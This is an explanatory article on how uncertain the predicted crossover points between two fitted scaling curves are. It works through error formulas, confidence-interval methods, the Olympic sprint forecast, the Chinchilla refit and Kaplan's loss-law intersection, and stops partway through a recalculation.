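# How reliable are predicted crossover points between two fitted scaling curves?

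## What a crossover between two fitted curves is

A scaling curve is fitted to data to show how a measured outcome, such as error or cost, changes as an input, such as compute, model size or time, grows. Machine-learning researchers fit these curves to small, cheap experiments and extend them to predict the results of large, expensive ones. Two extended curves will often meet, and the input value where they do is called a crossover point. Beyond it, the order of the two outcomes reverses. Forecasters have used crossover points to predict the compute at which one kind of model overtakes another, the date at which AI matches human experts, and the scale at which a defence overtakes an attack.

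A predicted crossover is usually much less reliable than either fitted curve. Its position depends on the difference between the two slopes, which is often very small. Errors that wouldn't ruin either curve's forecasts can then move the crossover by a factor of a thousand or remove it. A crossover is more trustworthy when the slopes differ clearly and the data come close to it, and most trustworthy when it lies within the range of the data.

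Physicists use "crossover" differently. In *Power laws in physics* (2022), it means a single system passing smoothly from one power law to another as its scale grows, so there is only one curve, and its slope changes.

### Loss, compute and power laws

For language models, the usual outcome is loss, a model's average prediction error on held-out data (text it did not see in training), so lower is better. The usual input is compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. One operation is a FLOP, and 10¹⁸ of them make an exaFLOP. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted roughly six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. They reported the totals in PF-days. One PF-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the number of operations a machine performs in a day at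 10¹⁵ operations a second.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports that loss follows a power law, a relation of the form y = Ax^k, where A and the exponent k are constants. The exponent was −0.076 for the number of parameters and −0.050 for compute, when the model was the best size for that compute. These exponents are small, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or about 0.89, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

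Taking logarithms of both sides turns a power law into a straight line. If L is loss, C is compute and α is the size of the exponent, then L = A·C^(−α) becomes

log L = log A − α log C

which is the equation of a line with slope −α. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the data therefore fall on a straight line. It is convenient to drop the minus sign and speak of a slope of 0.050, with a larger slope meaning a faster fall.

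The line cannot go on for ever. Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws that run down towards zero, while remarking that performance must flatten out before loss gets there. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor: a level of error that the fitted curve approaches but never passes, also called irreducible loss. Their formula, widely known as the Chinchilla formula after the model they trained, is

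L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. They explain E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would defeat even an ideal model. A curve with a floor bends on logarithmic axes. It becomes straight again if one first subtracts the floor, since log(L − E) = log A − α log C when compute is the only input. But nobody observes E directly; it has to come out of the fit along with everything else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which sets out this derivation, advises readers to treat the law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

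### The crossover formula

Take two straight lines on logarithmic axes. Let x be the natural logarithm of the input, measured from the centre of the data, so that x = 0 at the centre, x = 1 at 2.7 times the central compute and x = 10 at 22,000 times. At the centre, the upper line lies a distance d above the lower one. The upper line falls faster, and the slope difference is g. At any other x the gap between the lines is d − g·x, and it closes where

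x* = d/g

The derivative of x* with respect to g is −d/g² = −x*/g, so a small error δg shifts the crossover by about −x*·(δg/g), which is proportional to x*. If the slope difference g is wrong by 10%, a crossover at x* = 1 moves by about 0.1, or about 10% in compute, while a crossover at x* = 10 moves by about 1, or a factor of about 2.7 in compute. An error δd in the gap d moves the crossover by δd/g.

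Suppose that two training methods differ by 0.05 in log loss (about 5% in loss) at the centre of the data, and that their slopes are 0.050 and 0.045. Then g = 0.005 and x* = 0.05/0.005 = 10, so the methods should draw level at e^10, or about 22,000, times the central compute. If the slope difference were 0.006, they would draw level at about 4,200 times the central compute, and if it were 0.004, at about 270,000 times. A change of 0.001 in the slope difference, too small to see on a chart, therefore lowers the prediction by a factor of five or raises it by a factor of twelve. This asymmetry is typical of quantities calculated by dividing by a fitted slope, and GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, warns of it even for the point where a single line meets the horizontal axis. If the data are consistent with g = 0, the plausible range for x* has no upper limit.

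Each curve can fit almost perfectly while the crossover remains uncertain. Suppose the experiments estimate each slope with a standard error of 0.0005, about 1% of its value. That contributes an error of only half a percent to the forecast of either loss at x = 10. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the slope difference is 0.0007, which is 14% of the difference itself, 0.005. Changing the slope difference by one standard error either way puts the crossover between 6,400 and 114,000 times the central compute. The range is this wide because the two lines almost coincide near their meeting point. Even at ten times the crossover compute, the losses differ by little more than 1%.

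Forecasts of single curves can be that accurate. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model card from an open project that trains language models, describes a preregistered forecast, which the researchers made public before they saw the outcome. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 10²³ FLOP run and used 300 times less compute than that run. An error of 0.2% in the gap between the two lines in the example would move their crossover by a factor of 1.5. If the slopes differed by 0.001 instead of 0.005, the same error would move it by a factor of seven.

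Any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere, but not necessarily at larger inputs. If the steeper line is already the lower one, x* is negative and the crossover is at smaller inputs. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) has such a pair. A recipe that enlarges the model during training had a 1.6-fold compute advantage over the standard recipe at 10²⁰ FLOP, the end of the measured range, and the fitted laws predict a 2.7-fold advantage at 10²⁵. If the advantage shrinks at the same rate toward smaller compute, it disappears near 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 300 times below the smallest compute in the fit. The fitted lines cross there, but that crossover has no practical meaning.

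When the input is time, forecasters usually put only the outcome on a logarithmic scale. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, x is in years, and d/g gives a date.

### Crossovers inside the data, beyond it, and with a fixed line

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, derive a crossover of exactly this form. An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose predictions one averages. Given a fixed total number of parameters and the same training data, is it better to train one model with 2N parameters or to pool two with N each? Pooling lowers the loss by an amount that shrinks as N^(−γ), and doubling the size of a single model lowers it by an amount that shrinks faster, as N^(−α). On logarithmic axes both gains are straight lines, and the pair becomes the better choice above

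N* = [2a(1 − 2^(−α))/c]^(1/(α−γ))

where a and c are the fitted amplitudes of the two laws. The logarithm of N* is the logarithm of the bracket divided by α − γ, which is d/g again.

For Pythia, a family of public models with at most 12 billion parameters, uncertainty about the floor alone makes this crossover very uncertain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues varied the floor between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss) and refitted the loss law each time. The upper limit is the lowest loss that any model they tested had reached on the same text. The crossover ranged from 2.9 × 10¹² to 1.6 × 10¹⁵ parameters per model, a factor of about 550. The point at which three models beat two is further out and ranged from 1.7 × 10¹⁴ to 9.8 × 10¹⁷, a factor of almost 6,000. The more distant crossover is therefore less certain, as the formula implies. Both ranges account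 only for uncertainty in the floor.

The same paper also reports much more reliable crossovers. On specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, where the members of an ensemble disagree more, many of the ensembles have lower loss than single models of equal budget, and the order reverses within the measurements. For this comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues only had to interpolate between single models they had already evaluated, so they needed no loss floor and no assumption about larger scales. An observed crossover still has sampling error, but extrapolation distance (the ratio between the predicted crossover and the edge of the data) is no longer a problem.

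Some forecasts involve only one moving curve. For example, a forecaster may ask when a model's error will fall to the average error of human experts, and treat that average as a horizontal line. The slope difference is then the slope of the model's curve. With a slope of 0.050 and a standard error of 0.0005, a crossing at x* = 10 is uncertain by 1% of 10, which is about 10% in compute. Two moving curves with the same standard errors gave a factor of about four either way. A crossing with a fixed target can still be hard to predict, though. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) points out that halving the excess loss (the part above the floor) takes 2^(1/α) times the input. That is about a million times at α = 0.050 and nearly five million at 0.045. The line may also move if the experts improve or someone tests a different group of them.

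### Curves with different floors

If two curves share a floor, subtracting it makes both straight on log-log axes, so they behave like two lines. Zhao and Ren work through this case for two kinds of model with different exponents. The steeper curve eventually has the lower loss, and the crossing comes later when the exponents are closer together.

Different floors change the picture. The difference between the two losses is now

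(E₁ − E₂) + A₁·C^(−α₁) − A₂·C^(−α₂)

and if curve 1 is the steeper, this expression falls from a high positive value to a single minimum and then rises towards E₁ − E₂. With E₁ at or below E₂, it passes zero exactly once. With E₁ above E₂, it generally passes zero twice or not at all. In the first case the steeper curve has the lower loss only for a while, until its higher floor holds it up and the other curve drops below it again.

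Very small differences between the floors determine which of these happens. Suppose the steeper curve is E₁ + 1.00·c^(−0.20) and the other is E₂ + 0.90·c^(−0.15), where c is compute as a multiple of the centre and the floors E₁ and E₂ are both near 1.7.

| E₁ − E₂ | Crossovers, as multiples of central compute |
|---|---|
| −0.02 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 8.2 |
| 0.02 | 16 and 5 billion |
| 0.06 | 200 and 100,000 |
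| 0.08 | none |

A difference of 0.02 is less than 1% of the loss at the centre, and small experiments rarely determine a floor that precisely. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, had this problem when they compared two designs of the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. One design puts a normalisation step before each layer's main computation ("pre-norm") and the other puts it after ("post-norm"). Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling curves to models of 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Pre-norm was ahead over the whole range. Post-norm appeared to overtake it at some larger scale when each curve had its own floor, but not when the two shared one. The checks at 134 million did not show which way of fitting was right, because both extrapolated about equally well that far.

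The entropy of text does not depend on the model, so equal floors are a reasonable default assumption for two versions of one architecture trained on the same data. The assumption is less safe for different kinds of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds similar exponents but a higher irreducible loss for diffusion models, which generate text by gradually refining it, than for the usual models that predict one token after another.

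### Four sources of error

A predicted crossover can be wrong because of noise in the fits, a wrong functional form, a regime change, or a change in what the forecaster measures or compares. Distinguishing these causes matters because they have different remedies.

Noise comes from random variation between training runs and from having few of them. Lourie and colleagues made several independent estimates of one scaling law, each from 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed near the data but diverged when extrapolated, and the fitted floors varied widely. They conclude that comparing two curves extrapolated far enough amounts to comparing their estimated floors. More runs and larger runs both reduce this noise. Errors that both curves share, such as those from a quirk of the test data, partly cancel in the difference between the curves.

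More runs of the same size do not help if the functional form, the type of equation chosen for the fit, is wrong. Two forms can fit the available data equally well and diverge beyond it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a straight line and an S-shaped curve both matched benchmark scores over the fitted range of compute, but which one extrapolated better varied by training run and benchmark. The form also affects the estimated floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares a single power law with a sum of two on the same data, and the two sets of fits have floors of 1.042 and 0.106. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that even the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and held-out runs grows. Ordinary confidence intervals are calculated as if the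 chosen form were correct, which is one reason they are too narrow. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, nominal 95% intervals had only 61% joint coverage beyond the fitted range.

A regime change, or break, is a lasting change in a trend's slope. A fitted equation may be right for all the existing data and stop holding after a break. Slopes can change by more than the differences that crossovers depend on. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026), the local exponent of one family of small networks fell from 0.23 to 0.10 as the networks grew, though the higher figure rests on two or three points. In the example with slopes of 0.050 and 0.045, if the steeper line lost a tenth of its slope anywhere before the crossover, the lines would run parallel from there and never meet.

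The last source is how compute is counted and which equation is fitted, rather than the trends themselves. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute at a fixed batch size was 0.057, and the corresponding figure from Hoffmann and colleagues' work is 0.155 to 0.178. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the disagreement largely to two differences in method. One group left out the part of the model that encodes its vocabulary when counting compute, while the other included it, and they fitted different equations. Choices like these can make a predicted crossover badly wrong even when they do no harm to a single curve. Suppose that the steeper method in the example has an overhead that doubles its true compute. Its line shifts sideways by a factor of two, the gap d grows from 0.05 to 0.085, and the crossover moves from 22,000 to 22 million times the central compute.

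The choice of comparison matters in the same way. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared one pair of models, with 371 million parameters each, with two single models. The pair's loss was clearly lower, by 0.0056 nats per byte, than that of a 759-million-parameter model trained on the same data. The second single model was smaller than the first but trained on more data, using almost the same total compute as the pair. The difference in loss between this model and the pair was 0.00002, with a 95% interval from −0.0012 to 0.0014.

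## How to put a confidence interval on a crossover

Noise is the only source of error in a crossover that ordinary statistics can measure. The delta method, Fieller's method and the bootstrap each convert the standard errors of the gap d and the slope difference g into a confidence interval for the crossover. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, if its assumptions are right. Here the assumptions include that the functional form is correct and that neither curve has a break before the crossover.

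In the example from the last section, d = 0.05 and g = 0.005, so the lines meet at x* = 10, or 22,000 times the central compute. Suppose the standard errors are s_d = 0.005 and s_g = 0.001, and the errors in d and g are uncorrelated, as they will be if both curves have runs at the same inputs and x is zero at the centre of the data. The slope difference g is then five standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence that the slopes differ. The intervals below use a standard-error multiplier of 2, rounded up from 1.96.

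### The delta method

The delta method treats small errors as if they moved the crossover in proportion. If the errors are independent, the two shifts derived in the last section, δd/g and −x*·δg/g, add as squares, so

SE(x*) = √(s_d² + x*²·s_g²) / g

(If the errors are correlated, one subtracts 2x* times their covariance inside the square root.) In the example, the gap contributes 0.005/0.005 = 1 and the slope difference contributes 10 × 0.001/0.005 = 2. The standard error of x* is therefore √(1² + 2²) = √5, or about 2.24, and the interval is 10 ± 4.5, or about 5.5 to 14.5. This corresponds to between 250 and 1.9 million times the compute at the centre.

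This interval is symmetric around 10, but dividing by g makes the uncertainty asymmetric. If the slope difference is two standard errors lower, at 0.003, the crossover is at 16.7, which is outside the interval.

### Fieller's method

The statistician Edgar Fieller's method avoids the approximation by testing each possible crossover separately. Marvin Kastenbaum applied it to the meeting point of two regression lines in 1959. At any x, the estimated gap between the lines is d − g·x, and its standard error is √(s_d² + x²·s_g²). If the gap is more than two standard errors from zero, the data rule out a crossover there. The interval consists of every x that remains:

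(d − g·x)² ≤ 4(s_d² + x²·s_g²)

At x = 5, for example, the gap is 0.025 with a standard error of 0.0071. The gap is 3.5 standard errors from zero, so x = 5 is outside the interval. At x = 16, the gap is −0.030 with a standard error of 0.017, which puts it only 1.8 standard errors from zero, so x = 16 is inside. The interval's limits are the two solutions of the quadratic equation, about 6.7 and 17.1, or 790 and 28 million times the central compute. In compute, the upper limit is almost fifteen times the one from the delta method.

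Lye and Hirschberg, in *Ratios of Parameters*, recommend Fieller's approach over the delta method for ratios in economics. They point out that a ratio of two normally distributed estimates has no finite mean or variance, because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero. A crossover's "standard error" is therefore only an approximation, and a poor one when g is uncertain.

### When there is no upper limit

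If s_g is 0.003 instead of 0.001, the slope difference is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, so the data are consistent with parallel lines. Fieller's method then gives a lower limit near x = 4.4, or 80 times the central compute, and no upper limit.

The upper limit disappears because both the gap and its standard error grow with x. Far from the data, g·x dominates the gap and s_g·x dominates the standard error, so their ratio approaches g/s_g. If g/s_g is less than two, the data cannot rule out arbitrarily large values of x. Fieller's interval is therefore finite exactly when the slope difference is significantly different from zero by the same test at the same confidence level.

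| Standard error of g | Delta method, x* | Fieller's method, x* | Fieller's method, multiples of central compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.5 to 14.5 | 6.7 to 17.1 | 790 to 28 million |
| 0.003 | −2.2 to 22.2 | 4.4 upwards | 80 upwards |

Strictly, the second Fieller result also includes all x below about −50. These values correspond to a slightly negative true slope difference, where the lines move apart as compute grows and would have met at an absurdly small scale. Exactly parallel lines fall between this case and a positive slope difference.

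An early crossover is unlikely, and there may never be one. Reporting a crossover at 22,000 times the central compute "with wide error bars" would be wrong, because the data do not establish that the curves cross at all. The lower limit still lets someone planning a run at ten times the central compute expect the present leader to stay ahead, if the fitted lines hold that far. The delta method gives a misleading interval. Its finite upper limit, about four billion times the central compute, implies that the curves do cross. Its lower limit lies below the centre of the data, so the interval includes a crossover there even though the lines are ten standard errors apart.

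### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formulas with repeated fitting. It draws a new set of runs at random from the original set, with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits both curves and solves for their crossover. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the crossovers is the confidence interval. If the refitted values of d and g scatter normally with the standard errors of the first example, the bootstrap gives the same limits as Fieller's method.

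With s_g = 0.003, about one refit in 21 reverses the order of the slopes, so the lines diverge and the formula returns a negative x*. These refits should be recorded as having an infinite x*, because the lines never cross. Since they make up more than 2.5% of the total, the upper limit is then infinite, which agrees with Fieller's method. A program that discards these refits, or sorts them as very early crossovers, will report a finite upper limit instead. Averaging the crossovers doesn't help, since a few refits with nearly parallel lines can dominate the average.

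Sunbok Lee's R package *crossReg* computes delta, Fieller and bootstrap intervals for the crossover of two regression lines. Psychologists use such intervals to decide whether the lines for two groups cross within the range of their data. In a simulation study, *Confidence intervals for distinguishing ordinal and disordinal interactions in multiple regression* (2015) found that more than 500 observations were needed to locate the crossover usefully. Psychological data are much noisier than training losses, so that number does not apply directly to scaling curves, but scaling studies rarely have close to 500 runs per curve.

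### Overlapping confidence bands

Charts of scaling curves often show a shaded 95% band around each line, but the region where the bands overlap can be much wider than the crossover's confidence interval. In the first example, if the two lines contribute equally to the errors, the bands overlap from 300 to 20 billion times the central compute, while Fieller's interval runs from 790 to 28 million times.

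The bands overlap wherever the gap between the curves is smaller than the sum of the bands' half-widths. But independent errors partly cancel, so the correct margin for the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths, which is 29% smaller than their sum when they are equal. Errors that the curves share reduce the margin further, which the bands do not show. The chart can also make the crossover look more precise than it is, if both bands are thin but the curves are almost parallel where they cross. Plotting the difference between the curves, with its own band, is safer.

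### Women sprinters and the 2156 Olympics

*Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?*, a short paper in *Nature* by Tatem, Guerra and colleagues (2004), contains probably the best-known published interval for a crossover. They fitted straight lines to the winning times in the Olympic 100 metres, using data from 1900 to 2004 for men and from 1928 to 2004 for women. Both lines fit well, explaining 88% of the variance in the men's times and 79% in the women's. They predicted that the women's winner would first be faster than the men's in 2156, with a time of 8.079 seconds against 8.098 seconds.

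The forecasts imply that women's winning times fall by 0.0168 seconds a year and men's by 0.0110, so the gap closes by 0.0058 seconds a year. The lines are 0.84 seconds apart in 2008 and therefore meet about 145 years later. Tatem and colleagues used a simulation method called Markov chain Monte Carlo to estimate a 95% interval for the crossover, which runs from the 2064 Games to the 2788 Games.

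That interval is about right for the model. Refitting the 42 winning times reproduces both lines, and the slope difference is 2.5 standard errors from zero, just enough for a finite interval. Fieller's method gives 2068 to 2919. Using a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 2 lowers the upper limit to 2846, so its exact value is unreliable. The delta method gives 2002 to 2303, which starts before the paper was published.

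The interval is also lopsided, beginning about 90 years before the central estimate and ending more than 600 years after it. About half the probability lies after the 2156 Games, spread over centuries, although *women tracking men* (2004), an announcement from one researcher's employer, the University of Southampton, called those Games the most likely date.

Other scientists quickly pointed out the problem with the straight lines. Rice (2004), in *Sprint research runs into a credibility gap*, noted that the same analysis implies winning times below zero in about 2636. The women's line reaches zero that year, well inside the published interval. If the men's line held until 2788, the men's winner would take about 1.1 seconds. *The gender gap in 100-meter dash times*, from the teaching site Calling Bullshit, reproduces Rice's letter and describes another reply from a high-school biology class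 in Texas. The students objected to extending 104 years of data by several centuries without explaining why times improve. The site's authors suspect that the original paper was a joke about extrapolation.

Tatem and colleagues had tried other curves and found no evidence that extra parameters improved the fit. But fitting straight lines to the logarithms of the times takes no extra parameters, fits equally well, and prevents predicted winning times from ever reaching zero. This moves the crossover to about 2205. The slope difference is then 2.03 standard errors from zero, so close to the threshold that the confidence interval's upper limit is more than 10,000 years away.

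Whipp and Ward's earlier forecast had already failed. In 1992, they fitted lines to the average speeds of world-record runs and predicted that women would overtake men in the marathon in 1998. Rohrer (2024), in *Researcher bias and the enduring gap between the world's fastest men and women*, notes that speeds and times cannot both change linearly, so Whipp and Ward's model contradicts that of Tatem and colleagues. Rohrer also criticises Tatem and colleagues for using one race every four years when they could have used world records or many more competitions. Across the Olympic running events, the average gap between men's and women's world records was 10.2% in 1990 and 11.2% in 2024.

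The women's trend had changed before 2004. *PROGRESSION IN ATHLETICS?* (at-a-lanta.nl) corrected the older hand-timed results and split the data into two periods. The lines for 1948 to 1984 cross in 2068, while those for 1985 to 2004 cross in 1791, which means the gap was widening in the later period. A single line through both periods averages over this change, and its confidence interval doesn't account for it.

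Five more Games have taken place since the forecast.

| Games | Women, forecast (s) | Women, winner (s) | Men, forecast (s) | Men, winner (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 10.57 | 10.78 | 9.73 | 9.69 |
| 2012 | 10.50 | 10.75 | 9.68 | 9.63 |
| 2016 | 10.43 | 10.71 | 9.64 | 9.81 |
| 2021 | 10.35 | 10.61 | 9.58 | 9.80 |
| 2024 | 10.30 | 10.72 | 9.55 | 9.79 |

Each line has predicted winning times tolerably well on its own. The largest error is 4%, and both winners in 2008 were within the margins that Tatem and colleagues gave for that year. But every women's winner was slower than predicted, and the gap between the men's and women's times was larger than predicted each time. Calling Bullshit refitted the lines with results up to 2016, which moved the crossover more than eighty years later. Adding 2021 and 2024 moves it to about 2268, with a Fieller interval from about 2130 to beyond 5000.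 Twenty years of new data have made the upper limit less certain, because the slope difference has shrunk faster than its standard error.

The October 2004 blog post *Will Women Sprinters Win Men?* suggested trusting an extrapolation only up to half the length of the data, which for the women's times means until about 2042. The forecast crossover was 152 years away, twice the length of the women's data. The rule is arbitrary, but it would have excluded the crossover while allowing the forecasts that turned out roughly right.

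### Few runs and correlated parameters

Intervals for scaling curves are harder to calculate than intervals for straight lines. With few runs, the multiplier of two is too small, because the noise has to be estimated from the same runs. If the standard errors in the first example came from two lines with five runs each, the correct multiplier would be 2.45, and Fieller's upper limit would rise from 28 million to about 570 million times the central compute. The bootstrap is also unreliable with so few runs, since some of its samples contain only two or three different model sizes.

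A larger data set does not guarantee a correct interval. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to more than 400 runs. Under this formula, the best model size for compute C is proportional to C^a, where a = β/(α + β) and α and β are the formula's exponents. They published an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found this interval implausibly narrow. They recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. They then refitted the formula to these runs and to 4,000 bootstrap samples of them. Their estimate of a was 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, so their 80% interval was about fifty times wider than the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so the published precision would have required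 about 600,000 runs.

The cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program averaged the errors over the runs when it should have summed them. The resulting values were so small that the optimiser, which searches for the best parameters, stopped too early. The same thing happened in each bootstrap refit, so the parameters barely moved from their starting values and the refits gave nearly the same results. One of the lead authors confirmed this explanation.

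*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more precise reading of the chart and found an interval more than forty times wider than the published one. It also reproduced the narrow interval by using a common shortcut, starting every bootstrap refit from the original solution. A bootstrap therefore measures uncertainty only if each refit can reach a different solution.

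The correction kept the main finding that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, but it changed the recommended amounts. The published parameters implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit gave about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. At 10²⁶ FLOP and above, the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

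The same replication shows why the parameters of a scaling curve need to be treated together. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the amplitude B of the data term as 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, or 62%. The fitted losses are much more certain, because a larger B combined with a larger β gives almost the same curve over the measured range. When they put back five unusual runs they had left out, B rose to 12,530 and β from 0.37 to 0.45, but a stayed almost the same. Drawing B and β independently from their separate intervals will give curves that miss the data completely, so each refit has to supply a full set of parameters.

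Even rounding can break the link between them. The paper's text gave β as 0.28, while its source files had 0.2849. At 10¹¹ tokens, the rounding raises the data term by 13%, which adds about 0.04, or about 2%, to a loss of a little over 2. A 2% error in one of the two lines in the running example would move their crossover by a factor of about 50.

The uncertainty in these exponents is large compared with the differences that crossovers depend on. In the refit, α and β each had a standard error of about 0.02. If the exponents of two model families had independent errors of that size, the standard error of their difference would be 0.028. Any difference below about 0.057 would be indistinguishable from zero, and the confidence interval on the crossover would have no upper limit, even if both families were known to have the same floor.

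### Unknown floors and the choice of form

Having to estimate the floor makes the crossover more uncertain. Zhao and Ren note that it adds uncertainty tied to both the amplitude and the slope. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the Chinchilla floor at 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, compared with a published value of 1.69. If two floors have independent standard errors of 0.03, their difference has a standard error of about 0.04, twice the change that added a second crossover in the last section's example.

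The crossover x* has no simple formula when the floors differ, so the bootstrap is the natural way to get an interval. For each refit, one solves for the crossovers numerically and records whether there are none, one or two. The share of refits without a crossover is as important as the interval computed from the rest. Checkpoints from the same training run have correlated errors, so the bootstrap should resample whole runs rather than individual checkpoints.

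No amount of resampling will reveal that the equation itself is wrong. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared equations by fitting them to smaller runs and predicting larger ones. In the Chinchilla formula, the benefit of more data is the same for every model size. Their alternative, the Skaling law, raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

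This is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. In the fits to the two main data sets, k is below 1, so increasing model size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects.

On one set of 134 runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.2% of the variance in held-out runs within the fitted range, with an average error of 0.81%. On three much larger runs, at about 10²² FLOP, its error was 5.17%, while the Skaling law's was 0.70%. When Videau and colleagues repeated the fits on five subsets of the data, the Chinchilla formula's error varied by only 0.28 percentage points. The five fits agreed closely but were all wrong in the same way, so an interval based only on the spread between them would have been far too narrow.

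The Skaling law's advantage varied. On the largest runs in a second data set, Farseer, the two equations had errors of 2.46% and 2.31%. Another test on Farseer used runs with less compute to predict the 112 with the most, within groups that had a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. The average error was 2.34% for the Chinchilla formula, 0.80% for a nine-parameter equation, and 0.60% for the Skaling law. Fitting a separate power law with a floor for each ratio gave an error of 0.99% overall, but near the best ratio its error was slightly lower than the Skaling law's, at 0.77% compared with 0.88%. Extra parameters alone evidently don't guarantee better predictions, and a simple curve can work well when the planned runs follow the same recipe as the fitted ones.

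In the running example, a 2.34% error in one line moves the crossover by a factor of about 100, and a 0.60% error moves it by a factor of about three. Two curves fitted with the same wrong equation may share much of their error, and the shared part cancels. They share less when the models respond differently to size and data, and that difference is often the reason a forecaster compares them.

The two equations also gave very different floors. For the Farseer data, the estimate was 0.45 with the Chinchilla formula and 0.03 with the Skaling law. The standard deviation between fits was no more than 0.02 for either. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but cannot separate a constant floor from a term that falls very slowly. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the real floor is near zero. A crossover that depends on the floors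 is uncertain for the same reason, and the only way to see the effect is to repeat the calculation with several equations.

### Bayesian extrapolation

A Bayesian forecast can allow for several equations at once. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the curves that seem possible, and gives more weight to those that match the data. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a prior from two kinds of falling curve, one with breaks and one with a temporary rise. They drew 1.6 million artificial curves from it and trained a neural network to predict the rest of a curve from its beginning. Given the start of a real scaling curve, the network returns a probability distribution for the curve's value at each larger scale.

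The network's typical error was 2.8% on image-classification curves and 1.9% on language curves, compared with 4.1% and 2.2% for the best conventional fits, which used power laws with breaks. The network's confidence also matched its accuracy better than the alternatives' did on three of four groups of data. On the image curves, a conventional Bayesian fit of a single equation matched more closely.

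Distributions like these for two curves would give the probability, at each scale, that one has overtaken the other. This is more informative than a single crossover with an interval, and it also works for curves that may never meet. But Lee and colleagues tested only single curves, and errors of 2% or 3% would still be large compared with the gap between two curves near their crossover.

The prior also deliberately rules out further breaks in any artificial curve that was falling where the data stopped. Lee and colleagues judged these breaks too hard to predict, because allowing for them made the uncertainty excessive and the forecasts poor. The network's intervals for a falling curve therefore don't account for a break beyond the data.

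## The intersection in the first language-model scaling laws

In the 2020 paper that made scaling laws for language models well known, Kaplan and colleagues extended two of their power laws and predicted that they would cross at about 10⁴ PF-days of training compute, beyond which the laws contradict each other. Developers have since trained models with far more compute without encountering the contradiction, because one of the exponents behind the prediction was much too high.

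### Two laws that could not both hold

The first law describes efficient training, in which developers choose the best model size for their compute C and loss falls as C^(−0.050). The second law describes the effect of limited data. Kaplan and colleagues trained a large model on subsets of WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and ended each run when loss on held-out text stopped improving. The subsets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and loss fell as D^(−0.095), where D is the number of tokens. They treated this curve as a lower limit on the loss of a model of any size trained on D tokens.

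Comparing the two laws requires knowing how much data an efficient run uses. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute, C, as C^0.73. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much data. Larger models learn more from each token, so extra compute seemed to help more when used for a larger model than for a longer run. By the paper's calculation, an efficient run should stop while its loss is still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

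The data limit therefore falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.095), or about C^(−0.026), which the paper rounds to −0.03. The loss under efficient training starts above this limit but falls about twice as fast, so the loss must eventually drop below the limit. Beyond that point, a model would have a lower loss than the second law allows for the amount of data it was trained on.

Kaplan and colleagues put the intersection at roughly 10⁴ PF-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. They warned that these values could be wrong by an order of magnitude in either direction, depending on the precise exponents.

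They suggested two interpretations. The more obvious one was that the scaling laws break down at or before the intersection. The other, which they called a conjecture, was that language models have extracted all the reliable information in the text by that point and so reach their maximum performance. In that case, 1.7 nats per token would be a rough estimate of the entropy of natural language, and loss would level off at or before that value.

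### Recalculating the intersection

The paper doesn't show how it arrived at these numbers, but its published constants are enough to repeat the calculation. The two laws are

L = (3.1 × 10⁸/C)^0.050 and L = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095

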